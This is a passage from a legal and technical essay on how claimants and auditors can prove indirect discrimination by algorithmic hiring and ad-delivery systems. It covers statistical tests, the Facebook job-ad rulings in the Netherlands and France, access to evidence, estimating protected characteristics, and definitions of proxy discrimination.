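For a screening model, the pool is therefore everyone it scored, which is all 10,000 applicants in the example. The employer's existing workforce would be the wrong pool, because it also reflects who applied and who left. The US Supreme Court rejected a comparison of that kind in *Wards Cove* (1989), where the claimants compared an Alaskan salmon company's mostly non-white cannery workers with the mostly white staff in its other jobs.

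The answer is less clear for online platforms. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell ask who belongs in the pool when Amazon advertises a job. The pool could be everyone in the world the advertisement might reach, everyone who applied, or only qualified applicants. The last option is risky if the parties dispute what should count as a qualification. When Lord Justice Sedley allowed Naeem to appeal at an earlier stage, he warned that a pool should not "incorporate the disputed condition".

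The comparison also requires a choice of outcome, which can be a pass, a place in a ranking, or a delay, as in *Huskey*. A pass-or-fail outcome can be reported as pass rates or failure rates. In the example, group B passes at 62.5% of group W's rate but fails at only 1.25 times its rate, so an employer would prefer to report failure rates. The operator of a fraud tool would prefer to report the rates at which it clears people. If the tool clears 98% of one group and 96% of another, those rates look almost equal, but it flags the second group twice as often. An auditor should report the flag rates, because being flagged is the harm.

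### Measuring the gap

The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. Here it is 25% divided by 40%, or 0.625. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The model's ratio is well below 0.8, as were the ratios of about 0.40 and 0.37 for the Home Office's test.

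The four-fifths rule's official standing is weakening. The Office of Legal Counsel called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional but acknowledged that they were still in effect. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management dropped them from its regulations on 31 July. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. National Law Review notes that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. But the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate impact liability will not disappear with the Guidelines.

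A ratio does not show whether chance could have produced the gap. A standard test divides the gap by the variation one would expect from chance alone. Overall, 34% of applicants passed, so:

z = (0.40 − 0.25) / √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 15.5

If passing were unrelated to group, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. American courts have long regarded a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious, and here it is 15.5. The test is useful even if the model involves no randomness, because it helps show whether a gap this large could arise just from which individuals happened to apply, and so whether it is likely to recur with the next applicants.

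The two measures can disagree. If only 100 people had applied, with the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.625, but z would be about 1.55 and the employer could plausibly blame chance. With 10,000 applicants, pass rates of 40% and 38% give a ratio of 0.95 but a z of about 2.0. A significance test can therefore flag a trivial difference at a large deployer and miss a serious one at a small deployer. Courts also do not always apply the 5% level strictly. Kendall described all three disparities in the *Huskey* survey as statistically significant, although the reported probability of chance was only "under 10%" for one of them, the number of times customers had to deal with staff.

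European courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The law's wording has also moved away from counting. Britain's 1975 statute referred to a "considerably smaller" proportion of women, whereas the current test refers to a "particular disadvantage". Wachter and colleagues found that courts decide case by case how large a disparity must be, depending on the type of harm, whether a minority is affected, and whether the disparity reflects a wider injustice in that country. They regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly desirable, but it gives developers little to test against and leaves them free to pick whichever measure makes their system look best.

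*Seymour-Smith* shows how hard it can be to predict whether a court will find a gap large enough. A British rule allowed only employees with two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the ECJ said that this did not appear to be a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The following year, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large enough, though it held that the rule was justified. The hypothetical model's 15-point gap would probably satisfy a European court, but nobody can say how small a gap would still be enough.

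### Adjusting for a degree

The employer will probably reply that the groups differ in education. In the example, half of group W has a degree, compared with a quarter of group B, and the model favours people with degrees. Splitting the applicants accordingly gives these results:

| | Group W | Group B | Gap | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40% of 6,000 | 25% of 4,000 | 15 points | 0.63 | 15.5 |
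| With a degree | 55% of 3,000 | 46% of 1,000 | 9 points | 0.84 | 4.9 |
| Without a degree | 25% of 3,000 | 18% of 3,000 | 7 points | 0.72 | 6.6 |

Both gaps are smaller than the overall one, but neither is likely to be due to chance. If half of group B had degrees, as in group W, and the pass rates in the last two rows stayed the same, 32% of group B would pass instead of 25%. The difference in degrees therefore accounts for 7 points of the 15-point overall gap, and 8 remain. Among people with degrees, the model satisfies the four-fifths rule.

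Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a measure for this kind of comparison. The basic calculation subtracts a group's share of accepted applicants from its share of rejected ones. Group B makes up about 45% of the rejected applicants and 29% of the accepted ones, a disparity of 16 points. The conditional version repeats the calculation among people who are alike in some respect. It gives about 7 points among applicants with degrees and 10 among those without, or 9 on average when weighted by the number of applicants. By this measure and by the ratio, people without degrees are worse affected, but by the simple gap in pass rates, those with degrees are.

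The measure is meant to give European judges consistent evidence while leaving them to decide how much disparity is too much. However, someone has to choose what to adjust for, and that choice can determine the result. If the Supreme Court in *Griggs* had compared only workers with diplomas, it would have missed the harm the workers were complaining about, because everyone in the comparison would have satisfied the diploma rule and it would have shown no racial effect.

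The applicant is challenging the whole model, including the weight it gives to degrees. If a degree has little to do with the job, the 7 points are as much a part of the disadvantage as the other 8. Here too, looking only at the adjusted figures would incorporate the disputed condition, as Sedley put it, into the comparison. The employer could cite section 23 of the *Equality Act 2010*, which requires "no material difference" between the cases compared. But if every input that raises a candidate's score counted as a material difference, a court could adjust for all of them, and no model that used only those inputs could disadvantage anyone.

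It is better to use the unadjusted gap to establish the disadvantage and let the employer defend its use of the degree when it justifies the model. The law puts the burden of proving that the job requires a degree on the employer, and treating the degree as a legitimate explanation at this stage would remove that burden. The adjusted figures are still worth reporting because they show that the degree does not explain the whole gap and indicate where to look for a learned proxy. They also matter more if the applicant accepts that the job requires a degree and challenges only the rest of the model.

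Adjusting can also expose a disadvantage. Suppose half of group W and three-quarters of group B had degrees, and the model passed 50% of group W's graduates but 40% of group B's. If it passed 20% of the non-graduates in each group, the overall pass rate would be 35% for both groups. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would miss the 10-point gap between the two groups' graduates.

### Small and overlapping groups

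The psychologists in *Essop* put all non-white candidates into a single group, although they had more detailed data, because a larger group makes the statistics more reliable. The employment tribunal left open whether that was appropriate. Merging groups can hide a much lower pass rate in one of them. If 400 of the 4,000 people in group B belonged to a smaller community and the model passed only 10% of them, the other 3,600 could pass at about 27% and the group's overall rate would still be 25%. An auditor who splits the group to check for this needs enough people in each part and reliable information about who belongs to it, though the deployer may have to estimate membership.

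Combinations of characteristics raise the same problem. Suppose a different model scores 1,000 white men, 1,000 white women, 1,000 Black men and 1,000 Black women. It passes 30% of the Black women and 40% of each other group. Women overall pass at 35% and men at 40%, a ratio of 0.875. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is also 0.875, so both comparisons satisfy the four-fifths rule. But the ratio of Black women's pass rate to that of any other group is 0.75, which fails the rule.

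EU law makes such a disadvantage hard to challenge. In *Parris* (2016), a man's pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension to his civil partner only if they had formalised their relationship before he turned 60. This was impossible because the law did not yet recognise civil partnerships. The ECJ held that a rule cannot discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it does not discriminate on either ground alone. A Black woman challenging the second model in an EU country might therefore have to rely on the separate five-point gaps for women and for Black applicants instead of the ten-point gap she faced.

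## Getting evidence about a model that someone else controls

The comparisons so far require knowing the pass rates and which group each applicant belongs to. A rejected applicant usually knows neither. She knows that the employer turned her down, and perhaps that software was involved, but the employer or its vendor holds the scores, the logs and the model.

Evidence sometimes comes from insiders. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (October 2026) reported that former employees of a start-up in Alsace had accused it of building AI recruitment software that discriminated against women, older people and people of African origin. The start-up denies this. An insider can reveal an instruction to discriminate, but is less likely to reveal a learned proxy, because even the people who built the model may not know about it.

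An outsider can also send in test applications. A tester would need about 150 from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates are the invented model's 40% and 25%. The usual method is to send pairs of identical CVs under names that suggest different groups, which can miss a learned proxy. If the model ignores names and has learned its proxy from a mixture of job history, address and hobbies, both CVs in each pair will get the same score, and the test will show no gap even though real applicants from group B keep failing more often.

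Testing a system on real people avoids this problem, because their records contain whatever combinations the model has learned. The plaintiffs in *Huskey* did so by surveying policyholders. Global Witness, a UK campaign group, used a cheaper method to test Meta's Facebook platform. It bought job advertisements and looked at who saw them.

### Global Witness's test advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook can choose a broad audience, and Facebook's delivery algorithm then decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group* describes Global Witness's first test, in the UK in 2021. The group placed four advertisements linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed. To leave as much as possible to the algorithm, it specified only that adults in the UK should see the advertisements.

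In 2023 Global Witness published results from six countries: France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. It again used real vacancies from Indeed, with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and collected the results after about a week. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described this method in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The figures came from Facebook's Ad Manager, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

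Reports of the case often mix up figures from different countries. The table below separates them, using Arab News for the 2021 test and Ekklesia for the 2023 one.

| Test | Job advertised | Who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Six countries combined, 2023 | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
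| Six countries combined, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| France, 2023 | Psychologist | 88% women |
| France, 2023 | Pilot | about 75% men |

These percentages describe each advertisement's audience, not a person's chance of seeing it. If equal numbers of Dutch men and women use Facebook, a woman was about 32 times as likely as a man to see the receptionist vacancy (97 divided by 3), and a man was nearly four times as likely as a woman to see the chef vacancy.

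The test does not show why the audiences differed. As The Intercept (2021) remarked about a similar study, outside researchers can expose a biased result but cannot see inside the algorithm to explain it. One possible explanation is the price of reaching each audience, rather than stereotypes. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that fewer women than men saw. Young women were a more expensive audience because many advertisers wanted to reach them, so an algorithm that selected the cheapest views showed the advertisement mostly to men. Price may explain some of the skew for mechanics and pilots, but it cannot easily explain why the same platform showed vacancies for receptionists and preschool teachers mostly to women.

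The algorithm may also have been responding to differences in qualifications, since more women than men have trained as preschool teachers. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, a study from the University of Southern California, controlled for this by comparing pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. If the audiences for two such jobs differ, qualifications cannot be the reason. The researchers found such differences on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

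Global Witness's simpler test could not rule out qualifications as an explanation for its results. It did not need to, because in Europe the respondent must provide an innocent explanation once the claimant has raised a presumption of discrimination.

### The Dutch opinion

On 12 June 2023, Global Witness and women's rights organisations took the results to the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under Dutch equal treatment law, issued opinion 2025-17 on 18 February 2025.

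The Institute rejected Meta's argument that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute held that offering job advertisements on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law. Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, therefore had to provide that service without discriminating, whatever the advertisers intended.

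The neutral practice was using an advertising algorithm to decide which users saw which vacancies. The Institute accepted that Global Witness's research raised a presumption of indirect discrimination based on sex, so Meta Ireland had to rebut it. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used data such as age, interests, location and gender. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* quotes the Institute's finding that Meta Ireland "has not refuted that this data point can promote stereotyping".

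Meta usually answers publicly that it does not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. This does little to rebut a test in which the advertiser had not tried to target by gender and the difference arose later, when the algorithm chose an audience. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from what users click on. If women click on vacancies for receptionists more often than men do, the algorithm will show women more of them, and men will have fewer chances to click.

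The Institute also found that Meta Ireland had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it found, and had not shown that it had done so. This may matter more to other companies than the finding about the advertisements, because a company that has never tested its model cannot rebut a presumption of discrimination raised by outsiders by saying that it did not know how the model behaved.

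Global Witness's research also showed that some age groups saw the advertisements more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

Meta conceded that gender itself could be one of the inputs, so the case is not a pure example of a learned proxy. The Institute still classed the discrimination as indirect. It did not have to establish how much of the skew came from the gender input and how much from clicks, interests or location.

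The Institute concluded that Meta must revise its algorithm. Its opinions do not bind the parties, although some news reports describe this one as an order. A Dutch court would have to take the opinion into account. Meta declined to comment.

### The French decision

On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights watchdog, decided the other complaint, which also concerned Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements. Two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had brought the complaint with Global Witness, relying on the 2023 results. The Défenseur found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Like the Dutch Institute, the Défenseur classed this as indirect discrimination, although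 the wording sounds like direct discrimination.

The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the distribution of job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done. Its decisions are not binding. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, in the version that NDTV published, quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

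People who complain to an equality body need only enough evidence to start an investigation, which is an advantage over relying on testing alone. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes a "power to know" that lets the institution obtain information from private companies as well as public authorities. But the Dutch opinion took 20 months and the French decision 28, and an algorithm that keeps learning from clicks may change a great deal in that time.

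There is little sign that Meta has changed its delivery algorithm in Europe in response. Anadolu Ajansı's interview with Bannor, published in October 2026, a year after the French decision, mentions no such change. Meta had restricted what advertisers could target in more than 40 European countries and territories before either body ruled.

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to build a system that reduces demographic differences in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested that system using only an ordinary advertiser's account. It found that the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person. Outsiders can therefore use this kind of test to check whether a remedy works.

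### When secrecy counts against the employer

Few applicants can buy access to a hiring model the way Global Witness bought advertisements. Two European Court of Justice rulings help applicants when an employer discloses nothing.

The first is *Danfoss*, the 1989 case in which the court made a Danish employer justify its opaque pay supplements. The workers' union had figures for 157 employees showing that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The supplements rewarded qualities such as flexibility, training and seniority, but nobody outside management could tell how much each had added to a given person's pay. The union therefore could not have proved which supplement caused the gap, and the court reasoned that requiring such proof would make the guarantee of equal pay ineffective.

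The court also considered pay supplements for the quality of an employee's work. It held that if these consistently left women with less, the employer must have been misapplying the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work would generally be worse. A claimant could make a similar argument about a model trained on managers' ratings, since those ratings are also meant to measure the quality of work.

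An employer that has published only a list of its model's inputs should not escape *Danfoss*, even if the case covers only systems that totally lack transparency. Danfoss's staff knew the names of the criteria but had no way to connect them to their pay. An applicant who sees a list of 200 inputs without their weights is in the same position.

*Danfoss* still requires a figure for the group, however rough, and Galina Meister had none. She was a Russian-born systems engineer whose degree Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. In 2006 she applied for a software developer job at a company called Speech Design. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised the same job again and rejected her a second time. It did not say why, or whether it had hired anyone else. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin.

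In *Meister* (2012), the ECJ held that EU law did not entitle a rejected job applicant to know whether the company had hired someone else. But it also held that a company's refusal to disclose any information may help raise a presumption of discrimination. National courts should consider the refusal together with the other circumstances, which here included the company's failure to interview the applicant although it did not dispute her qualifications.

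The ruling gives weak support to a claimant who has no other evidence. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim. The ruling is more useful to an applicant who already has some evidence, such as a small survey of other candidates. She can ask the employer for pass rates by group. If the employer refuses, a court can consider the refusal alongside the survey. Otherwise, she gets the figures she needs for the comparison.

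British law used to have a formal version of this procedure. A claimant could send the employer a questionnaire, and a tribunal could draw an inference if the answers were late or evasive. Parliament abolished the questionnaire in 2014. A tribunal may still draw inferences from an employer's silence, but that silence is less obvious without a set form or deadline.

### The right to an explanation

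Data protection law gives individuals a more direct route. Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Companies have often disclosed little in response. *HRIA over de verwerking van persoonsgegevens op Facebookpagina's van de overheid* (2022), a human rights impact assessment of the Dutch government's Facebook pages, found that Facebook's replies to individual access requests had given no insight into the logic of its algorithms.

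In February 2025 the ECJ explained what the right requires, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. An Austrian court held that the agency had not told her enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement disagreed, and the dispute went to the ECJ.

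The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The agency also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company cannot refuse access on that ground alone. It must give the information it regards as secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national rule that normally excludes access whenever a trade secret is involved is incompatible with the GDPR. A claimant can therefore overcome a blanket refusal, though in some cases only the judge will see the details.

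The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the ECJ held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an applicant could probably invoke the right if a recruiter almost always followed the model's score, but not if the score was one consideration among several.

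Even a full explanation of one applicant's result may not expose a learned proxy, because an indirect discrimination claim depends on a comparison between groups. Suppose the invented employer tells a rejected applicant from group B that she would have passed without the gap in her employment. This may be true and useful to her, but she still would not know how many people in group B have such gaps, or how many people in group W the model passed despite one. If her score reflects many weak clues, changing any one of them may make no difference to the result, and the employer would have to describe a change in several at once.

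Explanations become more useful when people pool them. If 50 rejected applicants from group B each obtained one, and 40 of the explanations mentioned the same combination of traits, the applicants would know to investigate that combination. They would still need to find out whether the model treated applicants from group W differently.

When the deployer is a public authority, people can also request evidence under freedom of information law, but authorities can limit what they release. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes a request by French civil society groups about the system that the family benefits agency uses to score claimants for risk. The agency released source code for earlier models but not the current one, and blacked out parts of the lists of variables. Xenidis adds that it is hard to know where to send a request if an authority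 does not report that it uses such a system.

### Discovery in the United States

American claimants can eventually get far more through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. They can demand documents and data and question the company's engineers under oath. A judge can also order the company to let the claimants' expert test the model. Trade secrets seldom prevent this, because the judge can restrict who sees the material, sometimes to the lawyers and experts alone.

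Reaching discovery is difficult. A complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it if it does not. Discovery can formally begin while such a request is pending, but judges often put it on hold. The claimant may therefore have to show that a model plausibly discriminates before she has seen anything about how it works. Mobley did this partly by citing the time of a rejection email, and the plaintiffs in *Huskey* by citing a survey. Someone who has applied for one job and been rejected has few facts to put in a complaint.

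In July 2026, 26 employees sued Meta in a federal court in California over how it chose people for layoffs. According to La Télé's *Meta accusé d'utiliser l'IA pour sélectionner les employés à licencier* (2026), they allege that internal AI systems ranked staff lower if they had taken parental or medical leave or asked for a disability adjustment. Meta replies that people, not AI, make its staffing decisions. The company's internal records could do much to settle that dispute, but the employees will probably see them only if the court doesn't dismiss the complaint.

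A worker or organisation can seek evidence before suing by filing a charge with the EEOC, which can demand documents from an employer. Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of women truck drivers, filed such a charge against Meta, alleging sex and age discrimination in how Facebook distributed job advertisements. This route has become much less promising for disparate impact claims since federal agencies began to retreat from them in 2025.

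In Europe, a claimant with modest outside evidence can win if the deployer fails to explain the model, even if she never sees it herself. An American claimant may get to see almost everything, but she has to prove the disparate impact herself and can lose before the defendant discloses anything.

### Missing data on protected characteristics

Access to the model's records is not enough if they omit applicants' groups. Many employers and lenders never ask about ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Some fear appearing to use the answers, and others are not allowed to ask. US credit rules, for example, generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires lenders to record it.

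The most reliable solution is for the deployer to ask applicants about their protected characteristics, explain why it is asking, and keep the answers from the model and the recruiters. It should ask when people apply, because those who have just been rejected may be less willing to reply. Some will decline anyway, and if they differ from those who answer, the figures will be inaccurate.

Otherwise an auditor can estimate. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for studying health care. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, according to the census, and then adjusts that share for where the person lives. With two groups, the calculation is:

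P(B | surname, district) = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *w*)

Here *s* is the share of people with that surname who are in group B, *b* is the share of group B that lives in the district, and *w* is the same share for group W. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are in group B, and that three-quarters of group B and a third of group W live in the east of a city. Someone with that surname has about a 49% probability of being in group B if they live in the east, and about 14% if they live in the west. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

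The auditor then has to turn these probabilities into pass rates for each group. They can weight applicants, so that someone with a 49% probability of being in group B counts as 0.49 of a person in that group, or assign everyone to their more probable group. Both methods can produce large errors, which depend on how the model discriminates.

For example, suppose the auditor knows only the district of each of the invented employer's 10,000 applicants. Half live in the west, where 20% of applicants are in group B, and half in the east, where 60% are. The true pass rates are 40% for group W and 25% for group B. The model could produce that gap in two ways. It might ignore the district and use other clues, passing 40% of group W and 25% of group B in each half of the city. Or it might use only the district, passing 52% of applicants in the west and 16% in the east.

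| How the model produces the gap | True gap | Gap using weights | Gap using the more probable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other clues, not the district | 15 points | 2.5 points | 6 points |
| Only the district | 15 points | 15 points | 36 points |

In the first row, the weighted method almost misses the disparity. It estimates pass rates of 35% and 32.5%, a ratio of 0.93, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The method treats everyone in a district alike, so it gives group B some of the credit for group W's passes. If *q* is group B's share of the applicants in a district, the estimate of group B's pass rate is too high by:

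average of [*q* × (1 − *q*) × gap within the district] / group B's share of all applicants

This comes to 0.2 × 0.15 / 0.4, or 7.5 points. The error is zero if there is no gap within districts, as in the second row, or if *q* is always 0 or 1, which means the district identifies the group perfectly.

Assigning people to their more probable group exaggerates the gap in the second row, because it compares the two districts instead of the two groups. Chen, Kallus and colleagues analysed both kinds of error in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using mortgage data in which applicants' race was known. BISG is more accurate than the example's district-only method because it also uses surnames, but surnames separate some groups much better than others. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so for them BISG relies heavily on the address.

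The weighted method works best when a model discriminates through names and addresses, the proxies that an auditor would check first anyway. It understates the disparity when the model has learned a proxy from other data. An auditor who finds a small estimated disparity should not treat it as proof that the model is harmless. If possible, she should ask a sample of applicants which group they belong to and check the estimates against their answers.

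BISG also needs census data linking surnames to ethnic groups, which many European countries do not have. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) took a different approach to a system that the Dutch student finance agency used to decide whose grants to check. The researchers had records for more than 250,000 students, but no data on their ethnic background. Their tool sorted students into clusters with similar traits and looked for clusters that the system scored as high-risk unusually often. These clusters pointed to a disparity affecting students with a non-European migration background, which aggregate data from the national statistics office had also shown. Such a tool can suggest where to look, but confirming what a cluster represents still requires group data.

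### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. This makes it risky for a European company to collect the data it needs to test a model for ethnic bias. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a limited exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most recruitment models. They may use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

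The provider may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data, secure it, control who has access to it and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

As adopted, the exception covers the provider, usually the company that develops the system, but not an employer that only uses it. This is awkward because the employer is the one in contact with the applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which would extend the exception to deployers, such as the employer here, and to systems that are not high-risk. Who can rely on the exception, and for which systems, therefore depends on the version in force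 at the time.

The exception lets companies use sensitive data to test for bias but gives a claimant no right to that data. The ban on sharing the data applies to outside auditors too, although a provider could still publish pass rates for whole groups. Deleting the data protects the people in it but also removes evidence. A claimant who sues two years later may be able to obtain the provider's conclusion that its model was fair, but not the data she would need to check that conclusion.

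## Testing whether a model has learned a proxy and uses it

Pass rates can show that a model disadvantages a group, but not why. After *Essop*, a claimant in Britain does not have to explain the disadvantage. An American claimant may have to, if the court requires robust causality. In either country, or anywhere else, an employer will find it hard to justify a model that it cannot explain. If a proxy is close enough to the protected characteristic, the case may also become one of direct discrimination.

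Suppose the court in the invented case lets an expert examine the employer's model, along with the scores and group membership of all 10,000 applicants. If she suspects a learned proxy, she has to establish what Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well one can recover a protected characteristic from a variable or combination of variables. Proxy use is how far that variable or combination changes the model's output.

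An audit that tests only whether a protected characteristic can be predicted from a model's data will flag almost every model. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection of face photographs. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them, but a face recognition system trained on the same photographs does not necessarily use skin colour in a way that disadvantages anyone. An audit that tests only which inputs affect the score will also flag inputs unrelated to any protected group.

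Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, illustrate the difference with a bank that decides on home loans in four districts, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If half the applicants in each district are keen to borrow and half are not, three possible rules compare as follows:

| The bank accepts | Does district reveal race? | Does the rule use that information? | Gap in acceptance rates |
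|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the two white districts | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Everyone in one white and one Black district | Yes | No | None |
| Keen applicants in white districts, reluctant ones in Black districts | Yes | Yes | None |

The last rule accepts equal shares of Black and white applicants, but the Black applicants it accepts are the ones least likely to take the loan. Comparing acceptance rates would not reveal this, though anyone who can read the rule would see it immediately.

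### What counts as a proxy

Under the loosest definition, a proxy is any variable statistically associated with a protected characteristic. Tschantz points out that most variables are at least weakly associated with race. Even a strongly associated variable may not be standing in for race. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is associated with race, but a model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is relying on the cause of the disease. The strength of an association also depends on which people the auditor counts. An input to a hiring tool might be unrelated to race worldwide but closely related to it in Atlanta, where the tool is popular.

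Kilbertus and colleagues, whose work Tschantz and Weerts both discuss, define a proxy as a variable that the protected characteristic affects, directly or indirectly, in a causal diagram, and that the auditor chooses to label a proxy. On their definition, a model discriminates if changing the proxy would change its prediction, either directly or by changing other variables the model uses. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring software engineers that gives a lot of weight to years of programming and almost none to degree subject. An applicant who had studied computer science instead would also have started programming earlier, so her degree subject affects her score indirectly. A test that changes only the subject on her CV would miss this effect, which the causal definition includes.

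The causal definition excludes some obvious proxies. Tschantz gives the example of an employer that tries to avoid people with high healthcare costs by asking applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both more willing to do this and cheaper to insure, but neither effect causes the other, so willingness does not count as a proxy for healthcare costs. Applying the definition also requires a diagram of what causes what, and the two sides in a lawsuit are unlikely to agree on one.

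Datta and colleagues instead examine the parts of a model, looking for one whose result is both strongly associated with the protected characteristic and influential on the decision. To measure influence, they replace the part's result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random, and keep everything else the same. The part's influence is the proportion of these swaps that change the decision. In the bank example, if equal numbers apply from each district, swapping whether an applicant lives in a white or a Black district changes half of the decisions under the first and third rules.

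Under this definition, a proxy and the protected characteristic must also predict each other. Tschantz explains this with a gym that has separate changing rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number, so the number is not a proxy. If a model works out the changing room from the number, the changing room is a proxy. Without this requirement, a model's full set of inputs would nearly always count as a proxy, because enough inputs together can predict almost any characteristic.

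Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four requirements that each look reasonable:

- a model counts as using the protected characteristic if that characteristic is an input and influences the output;
- it still counts if a formula that predicts the characteristic perfectly replaces that input;
- adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference;
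- a model does not count if its inputs are unrelated to the characteristic.

Their definition of a proxy depends on how the program is written, so two programs could give every applicant the same answer even though only one contains a proxy. Indirect discrimination law would treat the two alike at the first stage, because their effects are identical.

Prince and Schwarcz define a proxy more narrowly, as something that predicts the outcome because of its link to the protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts health from membership of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts health only because it is linked to the gene that causes the disease. They contrast this with a hiring model that scores the vocabulary in application letters. If education improves people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, the model will disadvantage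 religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, so Prince and Schwarcz would call this indirect discrimination without a proxy.

This definition comes closest to how models learn proxies, since training rewards a model for reconstructing group membership only if membership helps predict the outcome. It is also the most relevant when an employer tries to justify its model, because a variable that predicts managers' ratings only by tracking ethnicity is poor evidence of who can do the job. But Datta's definition is easier to test, so an expert would sensibly start with it.

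### Measuring capacity

The most direct way to measure capacity is to try to predict the characteristic. The expert trains a second model on some of the applicants to predict their group from the employer's inputs, then tests it on the rest. The expert has to compare the second model's accuracy with 60%, because 60% of applicants are in group W and a model that always predicted W would be right that often.

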